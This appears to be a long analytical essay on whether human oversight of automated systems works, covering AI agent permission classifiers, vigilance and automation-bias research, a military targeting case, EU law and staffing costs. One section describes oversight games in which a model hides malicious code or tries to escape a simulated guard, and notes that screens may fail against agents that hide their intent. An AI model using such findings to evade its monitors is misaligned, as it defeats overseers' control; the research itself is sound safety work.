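Anthropic avoids most of this work by sending alarms back to the agent with an instruction to find a safer way. A person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. Anthropic reported that at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10 percent of sessions since mid-May 2026 had included at least one block. OpenAI uses even more automated review before its staff step in. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before the human response: probes of a model's internal activity, then an AI reviewer, an investigating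 agent and a further automated investigation.

In Anthropic's experiment with the 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed, so having people check as well would have raised the total from 937 to 943. The testers caught about 15 percent of the commands the classifier blocked, but only 5 percent of those it missed. Two checks add less protection than their separate error rates suggest if they tend to miss the same cases.

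Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because an AI model graded the harm and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

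The classifier is still not as good as a careful expert. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and acknowledges in its engineering article that auto mode is arguably a step backward for anyone who reads every request.

### Weaker overseers and stronger systems

An AI screen has to be able to recognize what the agent is doing wrong. This may be harder if the agent is more capable than the screen or tries to avoid detection. Anthropic tuned its classifier mainly for agents that were overeager or mistaken, so its error rates are little evidence of how well it would catch an agent that hides its intentions.

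In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had AI models play oversight games in which one model, the "Guard," tried to catch or contain another, the "Houdini." In one game, the Houdini hid a malicious function in a short program and the Guard had to spot it. The researchers rated the models using the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent has about a 9 percent chance of winning. Each model had a score for general ability and separate scores for how well it played each role.

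They used the results to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model were 400 points stronger in general ability than the first trusted overseer.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | find the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | spot a malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
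| Wargames | keep a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The debate figure is barely above the worst case of 50 percent, which a judge could reach by guessing. The estimates already include the best use of a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks the next. A chain makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed, and three steps that each work 80 percent of the time all succeed only 51 percent of the time.

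These are projections from lines fitted to the game results. Engels and colleagues did not test a chain directly. In the coding matches, even the strongest Houdinis did not win significantly more than 50 percent of the time against the weakest Guards. More capable models won more often because more of their malicious programs worked, not because the programs were better hidden. Many of the hidden functions would have been obvious to a human, and the models misbehaved only because they were instructed to.

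The success rates therefore shouldn't be applied to products like auto mode, but the differences between games are more informative. In debate, greater ability helped overseers and gave debaters almost no advantage, while in the coding game it helped the attacker more than the overseer. More or better AI reviewers may work well for some tasks and poorly for others, and code review could be one of the harder tasks.

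### When a computer can check the result

For some work, a reviewer doesn't have to be as capable as the author. In Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, a small program checks that each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and however clever the author was.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Lean verified a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 28 working years to read the proof.

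People still have to check that the theorem in the file is the one they wanted, because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Someone could define a term incorrectly, or include a condition that nothing satisfies, which would make the theorem true but empty. Readers also have to check that the proof doesn't rest on an assumption the author added, though Lean can list the assumptions for them. This checking is manageable for the Riemann hypothesis because the statement takes only a few lines and mathematicians had already added the definitions it needs to Lean's shared library.

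Software rarely comes with a specification that everyone agrees on. Suppose a company asks for a program that sorts a list, and the agent proves that the output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet that requirement. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, and a person has to notice if that requirement is missing.

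Claude has written machine-checked proofs for 123 software libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). A proof covers only the property it states, so a program proven not to crash with a memory error may still compute wrong answers. If a proof assumes that inputs stay below a certain size, a person has to decide whether that limit matches how the company will use the program.

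A specification can save a lot of review time if it stays the same while the code changes. If writing and checking one took three hours, that would be as long as 15 of the 12-minute reviews in the earlier example, and ten agents generate that many reviews in an hour and a half. The agents could then rewrite the code as often as they liked and prove each time that it still met the specification. But the proof would replace only the part of the review that the specification covers. A human reader might also have noticed that the new feature was confusing, or that no customer had asked for it.

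## Whether supervisors still catch errors

Staffing ratios don't measure how many errors supervisors catch. Supervisors can miss errors for reasons that adding staff doesn't fix. Their attention drifts when nothing happens, they accept wrong advice from a machine that is usually right, and they lose skills they no longer practice.

### Attention on a quiet watch

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators searching for submarines missed echoes. The psychologist Norman Mackworth simulated the job in a simple experiment, reported in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Participants sat alone for two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial, one step each second. Twelve times every half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps and the participant had to press a key. Participants missed about 16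 percent of these jumps in the first half hour, 26 percent in the second and 28 percent in the last. Most of the decline in detection came within the first hour, well within a normal shift.

The double jump occurred about once in 150 movements, and many overseers see serious errors much less often than that. Rare errors are harder to catch even when the person isn't tired. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. People who seldom found anything stopped searching each picture sooner. A later study by Wolfe's group found the same tendency in newly trained American airport screeners.

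If overseers behave the same way, they will catch a smaller share of a machine's errors as the machine improves. The reviewed output will still improve, but by less than the machine does. Suppose the pictures were a machine's outputs and the tools were its errors. A reviewer would miss 3.5 errors per 100 outputs if half of the outputs were wrong, and 0.3 if only 1 percent were. The machine's error rate would fall by a factor of 50, but the error rate after review would fall by a factor of only about 12.

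Assigning one person to every machine does not ensure that errors are caught. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her and did not correctly predict her path. The driver spent most of the last six seconds looking down toward a phone and looked up about one second before the crash.

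The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the driver's distraction as the probable cause but also criticized Uber for doing little about people's known tendency to relax when automation works well. Uber filmed its drivers but rarely checked the footage. About five months before the crash, it had also cut the staff in each test car from two to one. A second person might have noticed the phone, and Uber put two people in each car when it resumed testing.

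The operator in the Tempe crash was looking at a phone, which is a more serious lapse than missing a double jump on a dial, so the crash is not a pure case of fading attention. It does show that having one overseer per vehicle can fail to prevent a crash when the employer doesn't check whether the overseer is watching.

### Accepting wrong advice

Attentive people can still go along with a machine's mistake if they give its output more weight than it deserves, a tendency researchers call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious each looked. The radiologists believed that an AI system had suggested a rating for every mammogram, but the researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

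| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that tested its staff only on such cases would see no benefit from experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but there were only five of them, and they were still wrong more than half the time. Nearly a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate from a real product, so the radiologists should have been more suspicious than usual.

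Training people to use AI may not be enough to prevent this. A randomized trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed at least 20 hours of such training. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored an average of 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for the doctors who got sound advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the whole gap came from the three cases with errors, the bad advice lowered scores on those cases by an average of about 28 points.

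The trial was small, used written cases instead of patients, and relied on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which helps patients but also gives doctors more reason to stop checking. Users of coding agents, who approve nearly every permission request, may be in a similar position.

A human supervisor can also give the machine wrong advice. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the Austin, Texas, school bus case that Markey's office cited. On the morning of January 12, 2026, a Waymo with nobody inside stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. The car sent a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No," and the car then drove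 past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. Nobody was hurt.

The cause is still under investigation. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey raised the possibility that the agent had no US driver's license or saw an outdated picture. The first is unlikely, because the Waymo agents who don't need a US license work overseas. An ordinary delay is also a weak explanation, because Waymo reported an average delay of 150 milliseconds for its domestic agents, and several other vehicles drove past the stationary bus while the Waymo waited. A much slower connection that morning could still have contributed, or the agent may have misread the picture or the question.

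The car had correctly stopped, but the human check led it to break the law. All seven companies that Markey questioned said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. That safeguard is weakest when a car requests help because it is uncertain, since it then has little basis for rejecting the answer.

Six vehicles illegally passed the bus that morning, five of them driven by humans. But Waymo had repeated trouble with school buses. A month before the January case, it had told regulators of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles, and the NTSB began looking into another case on March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

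### Skills that fade

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the work they are least prepared to do. Designers automate the tasks they understand well and leave the rest to the operator, usually including taking over in an emergency. An operator who hasn't controlled the process by hand for months will do it slowly and clumsily, and an emergency is likely to need more skill than normal operation.

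Bainbridge also pointed out that an operator needs current knowledge of the process as well as long-term skill. Operators in some plants spent 15 to 30 minutes in the control room before taking over a shift, learning what the process was doing. Someone who has to step in without warning, such as a robotaxi company's remote agent, gets no such preparation, and neither does an engineer who returns to code that an AI agent has been rewriting all afternoon.

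The paper also argues that companies often install a computer because it can decide faster, or take more into account, than a person can. A person supervising it therefore can't check each decision by repeating the work in real time, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

There is evidence that doctors' skills fade when they use AI. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, examined colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish clinics, before and after the clinics introduced software that highlights possible growths on the video. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the software was introduced and 22.4 percent in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

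A fall of six percentage points within three months is large, but the study did not assign patients or procedures at random, so the patients examined without the software may have differed between the two periods. The doctors were also busier, since the data include 795 colonoscopies from before the software arrived and 1,382 from afterward, counting those done with and without AI. Tiredness or haste could explain part of the drop. The result is a good reason to run a controlled trial, but weaker grounds for assuming that any doctor who uses AI will lose a fifth of their ability.

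Some skills last longer than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with various levels of automation. The pilots' manual flying was a little rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display, working out the next navigation step and recognizing a failed instrument. Those mental tasks are closer than manual flying to what an overseer does.

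People can also fail to learn a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers, mostly early in their careers, complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50 percent on a quiz afterward, while the rest scored 67 percent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. One short exercise is weak evidence about the effects of years of work, but companies will still need reviewers in ten years who can recognize bad code, and people have so far learned to do that largely by writing code themselves.

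Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, when that would be too risky, practice on a simulator. Half an hour of practice in an eight-hour shift would use about 6 percent of paid time. The overseers of a machine that almost never needs help may need the most training, because they get the least practice on the job.

### A thousand targets in a day

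When a machine produces decisions very quickly, even an alert and skilled person may not have time to check them. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that 20 soldiers had used in exercises. US officials said Maven helped identify the highest-priority targets and choose weapons for them, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

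One reviewer working 24 hours without a break would have had 86 seconds for each of 1,000 targets. Spending an hour on each target would have taken 84 people working 12-hour shifts. The pace later slowed. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, puts the total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly one every four minutes.

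These figures measure the pace of the strikes, not how long anyone spent on a target. The Pentagon does not appear to have disclosed how many people reviewed the targets. Much of the targeting work also took place before the war. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that the military has built its list of fixed targets in Iran over decades, that military lawyers examine it, and that reviewers look at targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

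Sites struck on the first day included the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Other counts differ slightly, and a United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by March 11, a preliminary US inquiry had indicated that American forces carried out the strike, probably because of an intelligence error.

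The detailed accounts agree that the military's information was out of date. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and US databases still listed the whole site as military. According to Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, satellite pictures had for years shown a playground, as well as walls and separate entrances dividing the school from the base. The dispute is over whether AI and the speed of the campaign contributed to the mistake.

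Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed human analysts. They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, while this compound would have come from the existing list. They thought AI might have prevented the strike, because software can compare old and new satellite pictures, and because even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. But much of this account is about how the military normally chooses targets, and the sources didn't know whether anyone had requested such a comparison for this site.

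Later reports gave AI a larger role. In September, Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's unpublished investigation, citing officials familiar with it. According to Chennamkulath's summary of that report, investigators found outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. EconoTimes writes that Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired US general, told a conference in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

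The September reports are better evidence of what the investigators concluded, because their sources knew the findings. The reports don't show how much each failure mattered, and the Pentagon had not released the investigation by late November.

Both accounts could be largely right. If Maven drew on a database that listed the site as military, and the reviewers checked its recommendation against the same database, they would have found no conflict. Many more reviewers using that database would probably have approved the target too. To catch the error, reviewers needed different information, such as a recent photograph to compare with an old one, and enough time to look for it.

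An analyst had recorded changes at the site years earlier, but the note did not reach the people choosing targets because the systems were not connected, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes Los Angeles Times reporting. In the 2010 Uruzgan strike, too, analysts watching the video could not communicate directly with the troops on the ground.

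Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that reviewers have very little time to confirm that a target is legitimate. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, was more concerned about whether anyone checks the results of a strike. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and software that copies existing procedures can repeat such errors faster.

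### What the law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act has some of the most detailed legal requirements for human oversight. Article 14 requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

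These provisions cover much of what meaningful oversight requires, but they set no minimum time per decision, no maximum workload and no share of errors that overseers must catch. Article 14 specifies a number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, where at least two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Requiring that overseers be made aware of automation bias may achieve little by itself, given how doctors with AI training performed in the Pakistani trial.

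The high-risk rules have not taken effect yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment, which the EU Council gave final approval that June, postponed them, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027, to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028, to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, according to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

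The delay happened partly because the technical standards were not ready. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, so companies still had no official standard for showing that their human oversight was effective. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendment mostly gave the EU more time and left the Act's problems unresolved.

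The AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes. In the United States, the main policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It also calls for realistic testing, training, and controls that operators can readily understand. Senior officials must approve certain weapons before development and again before use.

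The directive does not require a person to approve every strike. The US government says people can exercise judgment over how, when, where and why to use a weapon without controlling it by hand. The "appropriate" level of judgment depends on the weapon and the circumstances. That flexibility makes sense for a system that has to shoot down incoming missiles within seconds, but it makes the rule hard to enforce. The directive concerns weapons, and it is unclear how far it applies to software like Maven that recommends targets to people. A commander could comply with it fully and still give reviewers too little time.

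### Green's case against required oversight

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argues that requiring people to oversee government algorithms can do harm. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of these algorithms, such as software that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. Green found little evidence that people can do what the policies expect. People often follow bad recommendations, and when they overrule an algorithm, they frequently do it in the wrong cases.

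The policies can then make matters worse by legitimizing systems that governments shouldn't use. An agency or vendor can answer complaints about a flawed algorithm by pointing out that a human makes the final decision, and the blame for a mistake falls on a worker who had little chance of preventing it. In Tempe, for example, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but found no basis for charging Uber, although the NTSB criticized both.

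Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using the algorithm at all and to show by experiment that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that evidence. An agency could not rely on its staff as a safeguard unless it had shown that they would catch the algorithm's errors.

This is a strong argument against treating a human signature as proof of safety, but a weaker argument that people can't oversee algorithms, because many of the failures come from conditions employers can change.

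### Conditions that improve oversight

Interfaces can make people think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Zana Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested several designs with 199 participants, who chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some designs made participants decide before they saw the AI's recommendation, or made them wait for it. These designs reduced acceptance of wrong recommendations more than explaining the AI's reasoning did, but participants still accepted some. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that chooses software by user satisfaction may reject the most effective ones.

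Employers can also plant test errors. Airport X-ray machines insert images of fictional weapons into pictures of real bags, then notify the screener that it was a test. This makes targets less rare, which should reduce the tendency Wolfe and colleagues observed. It also lets employers measure how much screeners miss. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs a week and one contains a real error. Collecting 100 real errors would take almost two years, and nobody would know how many others had been missed. Planting 20 test errors a week would add 2 percent to the reviewer's work and provide 100 errors in five weeks, enough to estimate a catch rate of 70 percent to within about nine percentage points. The test errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot them.

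Rotation helps with fading attention. Mackworth found that participants who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not get worse over the session. Telling participants after each signal whether they had caught it also prevented most of the decline. Under European aviation rules, airport screeners normally look at X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes and then do something else for at least 10. Keeping two screens staffed therefore takes three people instead of two, although whoever is off screen can do other work, such as searching bags.

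Some regulators limit the workload directly. In the United States, a technician who examines cervical smears for signs of cancer under a microscope may not read more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and must spread that many over at least eight hours, an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. The laboratory must also have a qualified person re-examine at least 10 percent of the cases that looked normal. Inspectors can check compliance with these rules much more easily than with a duty to provide effective oversight, though a fixed limit can become outdated as tools improve.

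In some settings, people do catch a machine's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a wrong score than a correct one, even though they didn't know about the fault. They had heard the caller's allegations and could look up the family's records, so they could check the score against independent information, which the reviewers in the Minab case apparently lacked.

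A larger success comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. The MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to one in which software first estimated the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In the software group, one radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest risk scores. Radiologists in that group did 44 percent fewer readings, yet they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual procedure. Cancers that surfaced between screenings, some of which radiologists may have missed, were no more common in the software group (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 under the usual procedure).

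The trial measured how well radiologists and software worked together, so it doesn't show how often radiologists corrected the software. But it is the kind of test Green wants agencies to run before they rely on human oversight. The hospitals also avoided some conditions that weaken oversight. A trained person still read every mammogram, which kept skills in use, and the software directed the second reader to the women most likely to have cancer.

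## Whether oversight gets cheaper as autonomy grows

The Swedish trial shows that oversight can take less labor without becoming worse. But the number of people an operator must employ also depends on how many machines it runs, how much support labor they need and how much of their output people check.

### A staffing model

An operator pays people to help or control its machines, to keep them running and to review what they produce. Adding up these three kinds of work gives a rough payroll:

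employees = s × max(D, N × r × h ÷ u) + N × k + V × f × t ÷ W

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | shift factor |
| D | fewest seats the operator will keep filled, however quiet it is |
| N | number of machines |
| r | requests for help per machine per hour |
| h | hours of human work per request |
| u | target utilization, the share of time on duty that people should be busy |
| k | support employees per machine |
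| V | units of output per year, such as rides or code changes |
| f | share of the output that people check |
| t | hours per check |
| W | hours each employee works per year |

"Max" means the larger of the two numbers in parentheses. Suppose 100 delivery robots each send two requests an hour, and each request takes three minutes. The requests create ten hours of work every hour. If staff should be busy 70 percent of the time, the company needs about 14 seats, or 71 employees at a shift factor of five. If requests became 20 times rarer, the workload would justify less than one seat, but someone would still have to be there, so the company would employ at least five people.

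### Estimates for three systems

The Reaper estimate covers one combat line. People control the aircraft continuously, so each crew position counts as one request that never ends. The three positions in the United States would take 15 people at a shift factor of five. The Air Force lists 31, because it plans on ten pilots and ten sensor operators per line and adds six people at the airfield. Support labor is 75 people counting only maintainers, or 108 if it also includes managers and everyone else who neither flies nor analyzes. Reviewing the video with crews of three takes about 15 people, while the Air Force lists 53 video and signals analysts.

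The robotaxi estimate uses the fleet Waymo described in February 2026, with 3,000 vehicles and 400,000 rides a week. Waymo doesn't publish its request rate, so the estimate assumes that agents answer one request every 5.7 to 20 miles, spend 30 seconds on each and are busy half the time. A rate of one request every 5.7 miles matches the 70 agents Waymo had on duty. For support labor, the low figure assumes one employee for every three cars, which allows about an hour and a half of cleaning, charging and repair per car per day. The high figure is Cruise's 1.5 workers per car, which is slightly too high because it included remote staff. The estimate also assumes that reviewers check between 0.5 and 5 percent of rides and spend ten minutes on each.

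The third estimate is for 100 coding agents that each run 2,000 hours a year and complete one change an hour. Each agent asks between 0.5 and 3 questions an hour, and each answer takes two minutes. People review either a fifth of the changes or all of them, spending 12 minutes on each. One to three employees maintain the agents' tools and access.

| System | Helping or controlling | Support | Reviewing | Total employees |
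|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Reaper combat line | 15–31 | 75–108 | 15–53 | 105–192 |
| 3,000 robotaxis | 100–350 | 1,000–4,500 | 10–100 | 1,110–4,950 |
| 100 coding agents | 3–17 | 1–3 | 5–24 | 9–44 |

Support labor is the largest part of staffing for both kinds of vehicle, at roughly half to three quarters of the Reaper's staff and at least two thirds of the robotaxi company's. Better driving software would reduce collisions and breakdowns on the road, but staff would still have to clean the seats.

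For the coding agents, review is the largest part of oversight labor when people read every change. If they read only a fifth, answering questions can take more time than review. The company can therefore cut most of its oversight labor by reading less, even if the agents don't improve, whereas a robotaxi company can't choose to stop charging its cars.

These ranges are wide because operators publish so little, and the figures for the coding agents come from invented workloads. Those figures are also based on 100 agents working only office hours. If the agents ran around the clock, answering all their questions and reviewing all their changes would take nearly 180 people instead of about 40.

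### Labor per machine and total labor

Suppose the robotaxi company's fleet triples to 9,000 cars while each car sends half as many requests as before. Total requests rise by 50%. At the same utilization, the company needs 105 agents on duty instead of 70, and 525 on the payroll instead of 350.

Halving the request rate reduced labor per car by only about 9 percent, because most of the labor goes to work other than answering requests. Including one support employee for every two cars, the company had 1,850 employees for 3,000 cars, or 0.62 per car. It now has 5,025 for 9,000 cars, or 0.56 per car.

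Total requests fall only if requests per car fall by a larger factor than the fleet grows. Waymo's fleet grew by half in about nine months of 2026, so each car would have had to make a third fewer requests to keep the agents' workload constant.

With software agents, greater autonomy can also add oversight work. Suppose the 100 coding agents improve so much that they ask half as many questions and finish two changes an hour instead of one. At the high end of the estimate, the staff who answer questions drop from 17 to 8, but the staff who review changes rise from 24 to 47. The company would need 58 people instead of 44, although labor per change would fall by about a third. To avoid adding staff, it would have to review a smaller share of the changes or spend less time on each.

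### How the Air Force's patrols multiplied

The Air Force's experience shows how far growth in use can exceed savings. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Indispensable Weapon* (2010), it flew five patrols in 2004 and 39 by mid-December 2009. In June 2007 it was flying ten a day in the Middle East and Central Asia and planned to reach 12 by fiscal year 2010. The 39 patrols in December 2009, early in that fiscal year, were more than three times the planned number. In 2016 the Air Force put the number at 60.

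At 192 people per patrol, five patrols would take 960 people, 39 about 7,500 and 60 about 11,500. To run 60 patrols with the 960 people needed for five, the Air Force would have had to staff each patrol with 16 people, fewer than the pilots and sensor operators alone. It looked for people in many places, including the Air National Guard, whose members mostly serve part time. The Guard went from six intelligence and surveillance units in fiscal year 2006 to 36 by early 2010.

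Drones also freed few people from other aircraft, since the U-2's flying hours held steady. CSIS concludes that the drone units were "additive to force structure and costs," because they met demand that crewed aircraft could not.

This is good evidence that total staffing follows demand, but it doesn't show what happens when a patrol needs far fewer staff, because staffing per patrol probably changed little in those years. Two wars drove the growth. CSIS suggests that drones for other jobs, such as aerial refueling, could save more, because commanders may not want so many more of those missions in peacetime. It adds that the services could keep some aircraft in storage and train their crews on simulators.

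The number of Air Force patrols also stopped growing, peaking at 65 in 2014, and in 2026 the Air Force said it could fill 56. Once the number of machines stops rising, any further drop in labor per machine reduces total labor. Patrols reached that point after about ten years. Software agents may reach it much later, since a company can start another thousand of them without acquiring aircraft or runways.

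### Why human work could dominate the cost

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) uses William Baumol's 1967 observation to analyze what happens when some parts of a job get cheaper and others don't. Baumol observed that industries whose productivity grows quickly, such as farming, often end up with a smaller share of the economy, while industries that improve slowly end up with a larger one. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve."

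Oversight could take up a growing share of costs as AI makes other work cheaper. Suppose a piece of software costs $100 to write and $20 to review. If AI cuts the writing cost to $10 and review still costs $20, review rises from 17 percent of the total to 67 percent. The customer pays $30 instead of $120, but even if writing were free, the price could not fall below $20. Baumol's argument also implies that review may become more expensive. If reviewers can earn more in other jobs where productivity has risen, companies have to raise their pay to keep them.

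Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model the same problem with what they call weak links, tasks that limit the output of everything else. How tight the limit is depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. For one plausible value of that measure, and with only two tasks, their formula becomes:

output = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ machine work + 1 ÷ human review)

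If machine work and human review both equal 2, output is 1. Ten times as much machine work raises output to only 1.8, and unlimited machine work raises it to 2. Producing more than that requires more review or automating the review.

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075 if AI continues past patterns of automation, but becomes explosive by around 2060 if AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry. Growth accelerates slowly in both cases because people still do some of the tasks. Jones and Tonetti call the simulations speculative. They used an AI research tool to estimate which tasks past technology had automated, and call that step "heroic." In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) adds that weak links can make AI more dangerous even as they delay its benefits, since damaging one link can disable the whole chain.

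Whether oversight is a weak link in this sense is debatable. An AI agent's code usually runs whether or not anyone has read it, whereas a car can't run without a charged battery. Companies can skip an optional step, so its cost may not come to dominate. The software company that He and colleagues studied skipped oversight for many of its changes.

### Verification as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build their theory around that possibility. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result depends on people:

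cost to verify = wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes for a mistake to become apparent. A compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, reports some errors within milliseconds, while a bad investment may not become apparent for years. Experienced people can often foresee the outcome, which lowers the cost of verification. A company verifies a task only if doing so costs less than its verification budget, the most it is willing to pay for safety.

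Catalini and colleagues sort tasks by whether they are cheap to automate and affordable to verify. Tasks that are both are in the "Safe Industrial Zone." Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify are in the "Runaway Risk Zone," where companies have a reason to automate them anyway. As computing gets cheaper, more tasks become worth automating, but nothing comparable reduces the cost of human judgment. They think this is why the first popular AI products made chat, pictures and short code snippets, which a person can check in seconds.

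Verification could become more expensive if reviewers' wages rise faster than their productivity. A reviewer with twice the experience costs half as much per task at the same wage, but if the wage triples, each task costs 50% more than it did originally. Catalini and colleagues call this "verification cost disease."

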